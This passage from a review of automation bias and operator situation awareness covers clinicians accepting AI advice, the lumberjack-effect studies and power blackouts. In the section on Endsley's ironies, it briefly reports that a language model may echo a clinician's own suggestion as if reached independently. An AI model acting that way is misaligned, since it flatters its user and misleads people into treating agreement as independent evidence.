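| | No source seemed to support the answer | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
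| Resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

Physicians rejected about two-thirds of the correct advice that could have improved their answers when it came without apparent support, and accepted about two-thirds of the wrong advice when it came with apparent support. Support made them accept more advice of both kinds, but they became worse at telling correct advice from wrong. If adopting correct advice counts as a hit and adopting wrong advice as a false alarm, their sensitivity (*d′*, from the previous section) fell from about 1.0 without support to 0.35 with it.

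Whether this helps patients depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees with the doctor. Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the model is right, counting only cases in which one of them is right. The doctor ends up with the right answer in 0.34*q* + 0.92(1 − *q*) of these cases without apparent support, and in 0.77*q* + 0.35(1 − *q*) with it. Apparent support therefore raises the share of right answers only if *q* is above 0.57. If the model is right in 90% of these disagreements, the share rises from 40% to 73%. If the model is right in only 30%, the share falls from 75% to 48%.

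The sources may not have caused all of this difference, because the researchers apparently did not assign them at random, and answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible in themselves. But randomised evidence also suggests that explanations do little to stop people accepting wrong advice. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

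### Endsley's ironies of AI

Forty years after Bainbridge's paper, Endsley argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that AI has the problems of older automation and five new ones. Models have improved greatly since then, and some of the five now apply more than others.

Her first irony was that AI "is still not that intelligent". She wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase information and predict likely words, and that machine learning handled new situations poorly because it lacked a model of causes. She repeated much of this in an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*. Her description of AI is now out of date. Even GPT-4, now an old model, did no worse than doctors who had its help. Her practical conclusion, that people would still have to deal with AI's mistakes, has lasted better. The physicians in the 2026 experiment still received wrong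 answers and often accepted them.

The second irony is that people understand a system less as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive. Endsley pointed out that machine learning does not produce explicit rules that users can inspect, and that a system which keeps learning can change until its users' mental model no longer matches it. Many language models do not learn continuously on the job, so their users are more likely to face a sudden change when the supplier replaces one version with another.

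Conversation adds a difficulty that Endsley did not discuss. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a model may repeat a clinician's own suggestion as though it had reached that view independently. An operator who tells an assistant "I think the meter is faulty" could likewise mistake the assistant's agreement for independent evidence.

According to the third irony, people compensate less well for an AI's shortcomings as it becomes more capable. They normally look harder when they know their awareness is poor, but automation can reduce awareness without their noticing. Endsley cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed the car's autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. These are self-reports, and both could be true if drivers looked around more at some times and paid less attention at others.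 The medical experiments do not settle whether people compensate less well for more capable AI, because they mostly compare right with wrong advice, or AI with no AI. To test this, researchers would have to give people a more and a less capable version of the same tool and record how often they checked each.

The fourth irony concerns hidden limitations and biases. Endsley expected people to start from the AI's recommendation and look for evidence that supported it, adding its bias to their own. Jabbour's and Dratsch's results fit this prediction, since clinicians who could have judged the cases themselves followed wrong advice. Endsley also claimed that biases become harder to detect as AI becomes more intelligent. Dratsch and colleagues chose the errors in their experiment, so it can't show whether a more intelligent model's own errors would be harder or easier to detect.

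Endsley's fifth irony is that natural language makes it harder to judge how far to trust an AI. When an answer is written confidently, readers may not be able to tell where the information came from, how old it is or whether other evidence contradicts it. Some tools now provide sources that can supply this information, as in the experiment with 46 physicians. But the physicians were more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when a source appeared to support it, so adding sources may not solve the problem Endsley described.

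It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from fluent language. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured prose increases automation bias, but reports finding no studies that tested this directly. The radiologists followed wrong suggestions that were only a rating category, so advice can mislead people without being eloquent. Researchers could isolate the effect of language by giving operators the same right and wrong switching proposals, either as a fluent paragraph or as a bare list of steps, and comparing how many right and wrong ones they accepted in each format.

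## Does more automation always leave operators less aware?

A control room can use a decision-support tool to list likely overloads, recommend a redispatch for each one, or carry the redispatch out. Many researchers expect operators to know less about the grid as the tool does more of the work. Laboratory experiments support this on average, but several found no loss of situation awareness and a few found a gain. One of the gains was among licensed nuclear crews in a realistic simulator, and researchers still disagree about what it means.

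### The lumberjack effect and the automation conundrum

The lumberjack effect is the claim that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but makes people perform worse when the automation fails, partly because they have lost awareness. The name comes from the saying in the title of *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021), which compares working automation to a standing tree and failing automation to a falling one. In the control room, a tool that carries out redispatch would keep congestion costs lowest while it worked. If it failed, its operators would recover more slowly than operators who had only had a list of overloads.

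Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a related problem, the automation conundrum. As a system becomes more automated, more reliable and better at handling varied conditions, the people overseeing it become less aware and less able to take over. Endsley (2018) gives two reasons in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*. People turn their attention to other things when they trust a system, and they process information passively when they only watch it.

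Endsley illustrated the problem with self-driving test cars. In 2017, Waymo's cars drove an average of 5,596 miles between disengagements, when the automation gave up control or the driver took it. American drivers averaged 491,641 miles per crash. A disengagement is much less serious than a crash, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the difference in safety. But a driver who intervenes once in thousands of miles has little reason to stay alert, and may still have to take over at any time.

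Researchers test the lumberjack effect by varying how much of the task the machine does, but to test what the conundrum adds, they have to vary how often the machine fails. The gauge-monitoring experiment in the previous section varied the failure rate and found no significant difference in how well people caught faults the software missed, but its groups were small and its software failed far more often than would be acceptable in a control room. Researchers have much more evidence on the degree of automation than on the failure rate.

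### What 18 experiments found

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the lumberjack effect in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work always at rank 0. All the experiments compared only tools that could be ranked this way.

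They then ranked the conditions by how aware people were. One condition ranked above another if people were significantly more aware in it, and the two tied if the difference was not significant. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two orders match completely and −1 when they are opposite.

Suppose people in an experiment are significantly more aware with the least automated of three tools than with either of the others, which do not differ significantly. Awareness is lower with the more automated tool in two of the three pairs, and the third pair is a tie, so tau, with its usual adjustment for ties, is −2/√(3 × 2), or about −0.82. The researchers averaged tau over all the experiments that measured the same thing.

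| Measure | Experiments | Mean correlation with degree of automation | Reported p-value (one-sided) | Two-sided p-value, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Manual performance after a failure | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 | 0.23 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 | 0.10 |

All four averages are in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts. They show how consistently the results went in that direction but not by how much, so a correlation of −0.294 does not mean that awareness fell by 29%. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found less awareness with more automation, four found no significant difference and two found more awareness.

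The statistical test was lenient. The critical values printed with the results are for a one-sided test at the 10% level. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction of each effect, but 5% is the usual level. Under the usual two-sided test at 5%, only the benefit to routine performance would be significant. The p-value for workload also seems wrong, since the test statistic beside it implies a one-sided value of about 0.11.

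However, the method may have understated the effect, because any small experiment that missed a real difference was counted as a tie, which pulled the average towards zero.

Another weakness of the awareness figure is that Onnasch and colleagues counted errors, such as following wrong advice, as measures of awareness, along with SAGAT scores and self-ratings. An experiment in which people made more errors with more automation could therefore count as evidence that they were less aware, even if nobody had tested what they knew. This is the circular reasoning that Flach objected to.

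### Is there a boundary between analysis and action?

Onnasch and colleagues suspected that most of the harm came from moving from software that analyses a situation to software that selects an action. In the six experiments that compared tools on either side of this boundary, the average correlation between degree of automation and routine performance was 0.68 instead of 0.51, and the correlation with manual performance after a failure was −0.90 instead of −0.34.

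They explained this with the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember things better if they produced them themselves. By this account, an operator who works out a redispatch from a list of overloads remembers more about the grid than one who approves a finished proposal. Onnasch and colleagues therefore recommended that people keep some role in selecting and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over.

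The explanation is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 is weak support for it. It appears to come from only two of the six experiments, because the other four did not report how people worked manually after a breakdown. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch reported both, one of them in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). The boundary was also identified by looking for patterns after the overall results were known, so other researchers need to test it on new data.

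The meta-analysis also cast doubt on the common advice to choose a medium degree of automation, advice that Endsley and Kiris's results had supported. Across the 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues found no optimum in the middle. They concluded that each increase in automation tended to bring both a benefit in routine work and a higher risk after a failure.

### An experiment that does not fit

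Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found neither a steady decline in awareness as automation increased nor a boundary beyond which awareness dropped. Thirty people performed a simulated control task, and the researchers varied how the person and computer divided the work of monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The automation failed several times, and participants then had to recover.

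Participants benefited most when the computer implemented decisions, but only while it worked. After it failed, those who had not been implementing decisions themselves recovered less well. When the computer selected the option, participants reported less workload and had higher situation awareness, but performed only slightly better. According to the boundary hypothesis, automating option selection should have done the most harm.

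In another result, performance was significantly worse when a person and a computer generated options together than when either did so alone. A tool that adds its own switching proposals to those an operator has already thought of could have the same drawback, perhaps because comparing them takes time.

Endsley has since suggested that awareness improved because automation frees attention, which people can use to follow the situation more closely, although other tasks tend to absorb it. This fits the finding that people monitored gauges well when they had nothing else to do, but is harder to reconcile with the meta-analysis, in which the number of other tasks did not seem to matter. Eighteen experiments are too few to rule out an effect, however, and grid operators usually have plenty of other work.

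### The nuclear simulator dispute

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that any of this applied to experienced professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used people other than students. Three of those four contributed a result on awareness, and all three results were zero. Without them, the average correlation would be about −0.40, so the negative trend in awareness comes entirely from students. But a zero meant only that the experiment had found no significant difference. Endsley noted that one of the three experiments had six participants and another had three in each condition, so they could easily have missed a real loss.

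In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested eight licensed crews of three in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the operation of an entire nuclear plant. Each crew used four versions of a computerised system that helped them carry out written procedures, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation.

In each scenario, the crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew could solve the problem by closing a second valve, called a block valve, on the same line. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown each made the relief system operate again, so the stuck valve became a problem again while the crew was dealing with other faults.

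Awareness rose with the degree of automation, which accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores. Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the failure. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Jamieson and Skraaning answered them in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and maintained their conclusion.

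Wickens and colleagues objected that the failure was in a plant valve, not in the automated procedure system. They argued that, to test the lumberjack effect, the researchers should have switched the system off without warning or made it suggest a wrong step, since a more automated aid might well help a crew manage a fault in the plant. Endsley accepted their other four objections but rejected this one, because many real automation failures begin with a fault in equipment that the automation depends on. The stuck valve also prevented the automated procedure from continuing. The experiment is therefore relevant to a grid tool that halts halfway through a switching sequence because a breaker has jammed, but it has little bearing on a tool that recommends opening the wrong breaker.

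To measure awareness, the researchers asked operators after each scenario to rate how important eight readings had been, then compared the ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues replied that an operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Endsley added that operators gave their ratings at the end, when they might already have worked out what had happened. Jamieson and Skraaning had wanted to avoid interrupting the crews, and pointed out that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures of awareness. They have a point about consistency, but the most serious weakness in the finding that awareness rose is still that their questionnaire did not test whether operators knew the current state of the plant.

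As automation increased, operators rated their cooperation with it lower and reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a talk by Jamieson and Skraaning on what appears to be the same experiment, gives effect sizes of 0.41 and 0.20 for these two ratings. Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the operators might simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. Self-ratings are poor evidence of awareness, but the operators' complaints are a reason not to take the questionnaire scores as proof that there were no problems.

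The experiment tested eight crews, so it could have missed a moderate effect on performance. With that many crews, a comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They calculated that this larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. The chance would be lower for a smaller effect, but the reanalysis makes a large loss of performance unlikely.

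The lumberjack effect predicts that automation improves routine performance but worsens performance after a failure. The experiment did not measure routine performance, but Jamieson and Skraaning describe in their talk an earlier experiment that did. Participants carried out routine procedures more efficiently with automation, and the researchers found no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. However, the reported statistics imply that only six people took part, and most of them were engineers who worked alone, so the earlier experiment was an even weaker test of what happens after a failure.

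The nuclear experiment gives reason to doubt that results from students apply unchanged to trained crews, but it does not show that automation makes crews more aware of a changing plant. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the question remains open for complex work.

The two sides also disagree about what would count against the theory. Endsley argues that more automation only makes a loss of awareness more likely, so a few experiments that find no loss do not refute it. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lumberjack effect is a general prediction, and that its supporters should either demonstrate it in realistic settings or revise it. Endsley is right that an average tendency can have exceptions, but supporters need to specify in advance the displays, tasks and workloads for which they expect a loss.

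Endsley also cites a published list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, 58% of which she classified as involving out-of-the-loop or awareness problems. These cases show that experienced professionals can lose awareness outside the laboratory, but they cannot show that awareness falls as automation increases, because the list leaves out flights on which the automation worked or the crew recovered.

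### Later experiments

Some newer results support the lumberjack effect, including one from nuclear procedures. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*. With more automation, operators had better performance and less mental workload, but lower situation awareness. This contradicts Jamieson and Skraaning's result on a similar kind of task. However, moving from paper to a screen also changes how operators find and read information, so automation may not explain the whole difference.

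Drivers with more automation also did worse. In *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, Downes (2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving systems recognised hazards more slowly than people driving themselves, and overestimated their own awareness and readiness to respond. The nuclear operators, by contrast, reported more difficulty with more automation, so people sometimes notice the problem. Drivers have much less training than nuclear operators, and may be less able to tell what they have missed.

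In Griffiths and colleagues' air traffic experiment, people with less automation recovered faster from a failure, which also fits the lumberjack effect. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports another air traffic simulation, in which a simpler aid highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict. The results suggest that giving people this aid alongside a more automated one could help when the more automated one fails and the highlighting still works. When the highlighting failed too, people were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to direct their attention.

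A grid control room could apply this by showing the contingency list beside each recommended redispatch. If the recommendation missed an overload, the operator might see it on the list. But both would normally depend on the same state estimate, so an error in it could make both wrong without creating a mismatch the operator could notice. The list would offer better protection if it came from a separate model or separate measurements.

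### When is a loss of awareness worth the cost?

A tool can make operators less aware and still be worth having. Suppose a redispatch tool saves 2,000 euros an hour compared with manual work. When it fails, operators who have relied on it respond later than they would have done without it, and the delay costs an extra 30 million euros. If *s* is the saving per hour, *C* the extra cost of a failure and *T* the average number of hours between failures, the net benefit per hour is

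*s − C/T*

The benefit is zero when *T* is 30,000,000/2,000 = 15,000 hours, or about 20 months of continuous use. If the tool fails more than once in that time on average, it costs more than it saves.

| Average time between failures | Extra cost of failures per hour | Net benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 hours | €4,000 | −€2,000 |
| 15,000 hours | €2,000 | €0 |
| 30,000 hours | €1,000 | €1,000 |
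| 60,000 hours | €500 | €1,500 |

The same calculation shows how much the automation conundrum matters. Suppose the supplier doubles the time between failures from 30,000 to 60,000 hours, and operators then trust the tool more and check it less, so each failure does more damage. The improvement still saves money unless the extra cost of a failure also doubles, to 60 million euros. So Endsley could be entirely right about awareness, and the more reliable tool could still be the better choice.

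The tool's failure rate is hard to measure. If the tool fails at random, once every 15,000 hours on average, it has a 37% chance of running for its first 15,000 hours without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less often than that, a control room would have to run it for about 45,000 hours, or just over five years, without a single failure. Several control rooms could reach that total sooner by pooling their hours, but a major software update might make the earlier hours irrelevant. Failures may also be more common when the grid is under unusual strain, which is when they do the most damage.

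The 30 million euros is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how much awareness operators lose and what they would have done with it. A transmission system operator could get a first estimate in a training simulator by having one group of operators use the tool for several weeks while another group worked manually. Both groups would then face the same overload, the first with a tool that fails during it and the second with no tool. The difference in how long the two groups took to make the grid secure again, and in how many customers lost power, would give a rough cost for that company's staff and tool.

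## What did operators know during major blackouts?

Investigators of a real blackout often have recorded telephone calls, computer logs and operators' notes from before the power failed, although they cannot freeze the grid to question its operators. The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 is especially well documented. It affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, and some areas had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon almost minute by minute.

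### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The blackout began in the grid of FirstEnergy, a utility that served Cleveland and Akron. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator was the Midwest ISO (MISO). A neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), had a different coordinator, PJM.

It was an ordinary summer afternoon with heavy air conditioning use. Two generating units that supported the voltage around Cleveland were already out of service, and a third shut down at 13:31. The grid could still withstand the loss of any single line or generator. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's main lines touched overgrown trees and tripped. None was loaded beyond its emergency rating, and the first was carrying only 44% of it. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

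The table applies Endsley's three levels to the main steps.

| Time | What operators had in front of them | What was true | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 to 15:41 | MISO had no up-to-date contingency analysis for most of this time | An analyst had left the automatic runs off, and the model later contained a wrong line status | Perception of the software's own condition |
| From 14:14 | FirstEnergy received no new alarms | The alarm software had stalled | Perception |
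| 14:32 | AEP reported a trip on the Star–South Canton line, but FirstEnergy had no alarm for it | The line had tripped and reclosed five minutes earlier | Comprehension |
| 15:05 | FirstEnergy had no alarm, and MISO had a list of breaker changes | The Harding–Chamberlin line was out and the grid was no longer N-1 secure | Perception at FirstEnergy, comprehension at MISO |
| 15:35 | AEP and PJM saw an overload on Star–South Canton | The Hanna–Juniper line had tripped three minutes earlier, and the relief they were planning would hardly have helped | Comprehension and projection |
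| 15:56 | PJM told FirstEnergy that its Sammis–Star line was overloaded | FirstEnergy's own grid was collapsing, but its staff thought the trouble was at AEP | Comprehension |

MISO's problem started at 12:15, when its state estimator's results stopped matching the meter readings because the model showed a line as in service when it was out. An analyst corrected the model and got a good result at 13:00. But while looking for the fault, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

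MISO's staff discovered this at about 14:40, but by then another line had tripped, in an area that PJM supervised, and the estimator failed again. At 15:09 a MISO operator wrongly told the engineer that this line was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the model work on that assumption, until MISO phoned PJM and learned that the line was out. Contingency analysis was working again at 15:41 and running automatically at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

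MISO received the signals that the breakers on Harding–Chamberlin had opened. But its software did not link breakers to lines, so an operator would have had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. Nobody at MISO realised that the line was out until they read the breaker log that evening.

FirstEnergy had its own contingency analysis. Its automatic operation had caused problems since 1995, and nobody consulted it that afternoon.

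### Why a silent alarm failure is worse than a visible one

Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the server running the software failed, and the system automatically moved all the server's programs, including the stalled alarm software, to a backup server. The backup failed 13 minutes later.

Both failures sent automatic pages to FirstEnergy's IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. The diagnostics showed every process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. They did not check the alarms with the control room, which was still not receiving any. The operators had not known about the failures. The first evidence that anyone in the control room recognised a computer problem is a call to IT at 15:42, almost an hour and a half after the last valid alarm.

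The rest of the system kept collecting accurate data for much of this time and sent it to MISO and AEP as usual. If FirstEnergy's operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have checked the screens by hand, though the task force notes that finding the relevant ones quickly would have been difficult. They could also have phoned neighbouring operators and sent staff to substations. They did none of this in time, because an absence of alarms normally means that the grid has no problems.

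The lack of alarms also made operators discount correct information. Suppose a neighbour reports a line trip, such reports are right 90% of the time, and a working alarm system misses one trip in 1,000, but the operator has received no alarm.

| What the operator believes about the alarms | Probability that the line tripped |
|---|---|
| They are certainly working | 1% |
| There is a 5% chance that they have failed | 31% |
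| They have certainly failed | 90% |

An operator who is certain that the alarms work can reasonably dismiss the caller, but even a small doubt is reason to check the breaker. FirstEnergy's staff had reason for some doubt because the alarm program had failed before. One employee told investigators that such failures were not unusual.

Late discovery also made repair harder. Fixing the alarms required a complete restart of the control system, during which operators would have had even fewer functions. They might have accepted that at 14:14, when all the main lines were in service, but by the time IT staff discussed it with them, after 15:42, they thought the grid was too precarious. FirstEnergy did the restart early the next morning, and it worked.

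Some paper charts also stopped recording new data but kept scrolling while their pens repeated the last valid measurement, so a frozen reading looked like a steady one. There is no sign that any operator reported this problem. FirstEnergy's control room also had no wall diagram that might have shown which lines were out, and its control system had no alarm to warn operators that the alarm system had failed.

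### The telephone calls

AEP called FirstEnergy at 14:32 to ask about the trip on Star–South Canton, a line the two companies shared. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no sign of it. At 14:51 they discussed the call and were concerned that they had no record of the trip, but they did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19, now with confirmation from its substation, and FirstEnergy again answered that it had no alarms and so saw no problem.

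After 15:32 the calls came more often. Operators at two power plants reported voltage spikes, and staff at a FirstEnergy control centre in Pennsylvania asked whether something had happened. An operator in Ohio concluded that it must be "somebody else's problem". At 15:46 the Perry nuclear plant called for the third time to warn that it was close to shutting down. Ten minutes later, when PJM reported the overload on Sammis–Star, FirstEnergy still thought that "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

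This is what Endsley calls a representational error. The operators believed the grid was healthy, and they interpreted each new report of trouble as a problem somewhere else. The way they worked made this belief harder to correct. One operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from those responsible for the lines. Each kept a separate handwritten log, and there was no systematic briefing at shift changes, so the clues reached different people, who rarely passed them on. FirstEnergy's operators also had no simulator training in emergencies.

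PJM's warning at 15:56 may also have been hard to confirm because the companies used different ratings for the Sammis–Star line. FirstEnergy rated it at 1,310 MVA (a unit of power much like the megawatt), while PJM, MISO and AEP used an emergency rating of 1,076 MVA. A flow of 1,200 MVA would have been 12% over PJM's limit but 8% under FirstEnergy's, so operators in the two control rooms could have agreed on the reading and still disagreed about whether there was an emergency.

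### When the cascade outran people

After the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes under the reliability rules to make its grid N-1 secure again. The Hanna–Juniper line tripped after 26 minutes. Even an operator who noticed the first loss immediately would have been too late to prepare for the second if they had used all the time the rules allowed.

Most remedies were also too weak or too slow. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to cut 350 MW of power trades to relieve the Star–South Canton line. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect, but the line tripped for good six minutes after the request. Most of the line's load was power for FirstEnergy's own customers, so cutting trades could not have relieved much of it. The task force found that changing generators' output would not have solved the problem either.

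The remaining option was to cut off customers. According to the task force's simulations, cutting up to 1,000 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service, though it might not have saved the Star–South Canton line, which was already touching a tree. Later, operators would have had to cut 1,500 MW, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total demand. An operator who recognised the problem sooner could therefore have prevented the blackout with a smaller cut.

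According to one passage in the report, cutting 1,500 MW of load at any time before Sammis–Star tripped could have prevented the blackout, but according to another, it may already have been too late by 15:46. The passages may differ partly because cutting load takes time. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers by remote control, and for larger cuts it planned to call out staff to operate switches. Its shift supervisor told a manager at about 15:45 that they seemed to be losing the system, but FirstEnergy never declared an emergency or began cutting load.

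The Sammis–Star line tripped at 16:05:57 without touching a tree. Its relay measured a high current and a low voltage, which it could not distinguish from a distant short circuit. For the next three minutes the grid settled after each further loss. After 16:08:59 lines and power stations tripped much faster, and by 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down. No operator could have followed or stopped these events.

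### Two grids whose operators could not see next door

FirstEnergy's operators lost sight of their own grid. In two other disturbances, the missing knowledge was mainly about a neighbour's.

On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German transmission system operator E.ON Netz switched off a line across the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass beneath. Power moved to other routes, including a line that E.ON shared with its neighbour RWE. RWE's end of that line had lower limits than E.ON's, and E.ON's operators did not take this into account. About half an hour after the switching, they closed a coupler in a substation to reduce the flow on the shared line, without calculating the effect. The flow rose instead, the line tripped, and others tripped within seconds.

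At around 22:10 the grid of continental Europe split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power, according to Modern Power Systems. The operators had seen the heavy flow, so they mainly failed at projection. A power-flow calculation using RWE's limits could have corrected their projection before they operated the coupler. UCTE, the grid operators' association, investigated, and its *Final Report* has separate sections on dispatcher training and on communication between transmission system operators.

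The second case began in the south-western United States on 8 September 2011, when a single 500 kV line tripped during maintenance work. *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations* (Mirheydar, 2012) describes how the line's power moved to lower-voltage networks, where voltages fell and equipment became overloaded. The disturbance lasted 11 minutes and left about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico without power. The whole San Diego area lost power, according to NERC's *September 2011 Southwest Blackout Event*.

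An N-1 secure grid should not black out when it loses one line, but nobody knew that this grid was insecure. The findings listed in Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Release Report on the September 2011 Blackout* (2012) largely explain why. Operators could not see neighbouring networks in real time, and the models they used for next-day studies contained outdated information about those networks. They had also failed to recognise that equipment below 100 kV could affect the main grid, and had not studied how the automatic protection schemes would interact.

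American reliability rules give operators at most 30 minutes to correct a violation that could start a spreading blackout. This blackout ran its course in 11 minutes. A fully alert operator might have limited the damage, but only after working out what was happening in networks not shown on the screen. The best opportunity was probably the day before, when engineers with an accurate model could have found that losing this line was dangerous.

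### Iberia, 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal affected 55 million people, according to Bialek (2026), and was the first in Europe to result from excessive voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) begins its explanation with reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded lines supply it, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power.

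Operators had about two hours of warning that something was unusual. Voltages began to fluctuate noticeably at 10:30 but stayed within the permitted range. Shortly after noon, power and voltage began to oscillate. A second oscillation, between generators in different parts of Europe, lasted from 12:19 to 12:22. The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure by switching in extra lines, reducing exports from Spain to France and changing how a direct-current link between the countries worked.

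These measures stopped the oscillations, but they also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, while the voltage was low during the oscillations. Operators in Spain connect these reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

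| Time | Event | Seconds since the first major trip |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation trips near Granada | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips in Badajoz | 19 |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW trips in five provinces | 20 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | 22 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | 24 |

The plants had been absorbing reactive power, so when they tripped, the voltage rose and tripped other plants. Automatic load shedding started but could not help, because disconnecting customers does not lower an excessive voltage.

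No operator could have noticed the first trip at 12:32:57, understood it and connected enough reactors in 22 seconds, so better awareness could have helped only before the trip. In an assessment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an engineering professor said manual switching was too slow for events of this kind.

Even then, the voltages on the operators' screens gave little reason for alarm. The upper limit on Spain's 400 kV grid is 435 kV. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the transmission side of the first generator transformer was at 417.9 kV when the transformer tripped. The last readings near the plants in Badajoz were between about 430 and 434 kV. Operators could see that these voltages were permitted, but apparently not how close some plants were to disconnecting themselves. ENTSO-E found that many plants' protection settings departed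 from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. It also found that renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power to the voltage, and that some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have.

An operator who had known all this at 12:22 might have connected reactors before the voltage climbed. But standard security software would not have revealed it, because these tools do not use plants' relay settings or compare the speed of controls with the relays' delays (*The Race between Protection and Control*, 2026). In Pew's terms, the awareness that could have prevented the blackout was ideal but perhaps not attainable in that control room. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the operators' measures, which damped the oscillations but could also use up the margin against high voltage.

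People could have changed the outcome still earlier, through planning. A generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica, the transmission system operator, replaced it overnight but decided after a morning security assessment that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. The Spanish government's inquiry found planning failures and too little capacity to control voltage, according to *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025). Red Eléctrica (2026) denies fault and says the expert panel found no conduct on its part that could have caused the blackout. The panel's purpose was technical, and it did not assign liability.

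### How much time does awareness need?

Awareness can change the outcome only if

*time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act*

| Blackout | Period in which people could still act | Final cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 60 minutes from the loss of N-1 security to the loss of Sammis–Star | About 7 minutes |
| 2006 | About 30 minutes from switching off the line to closing the coupler | Seconds |
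| 2011 | The day-ahead study, and perhaps the first of the 11 minutes | Minutes |
| 2025 | The morning's planning and the 10 minutes after the second oscillation | 22 seconds from the first major trip to the loss of synchronism |

In 2003, operators spent almost the whole hour noticing and understanding the problem. A working alarm or a shared log would have shortened both steps. In Spain, once plants began to trip, connecting the reactors by hand would have taken too long even if operators had noticed, understood and decided instantly, and only automatic equipment could have acted fast enough.

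The same blackout can contain both kinds of event. In the 2003 blackout, a better display would have been extremely valuable at 15:05 but useless after 16:10, because the final minutes were as far beyond human control as the final seconds of the 2025 blackout.

### Counting lost awareness as a cause

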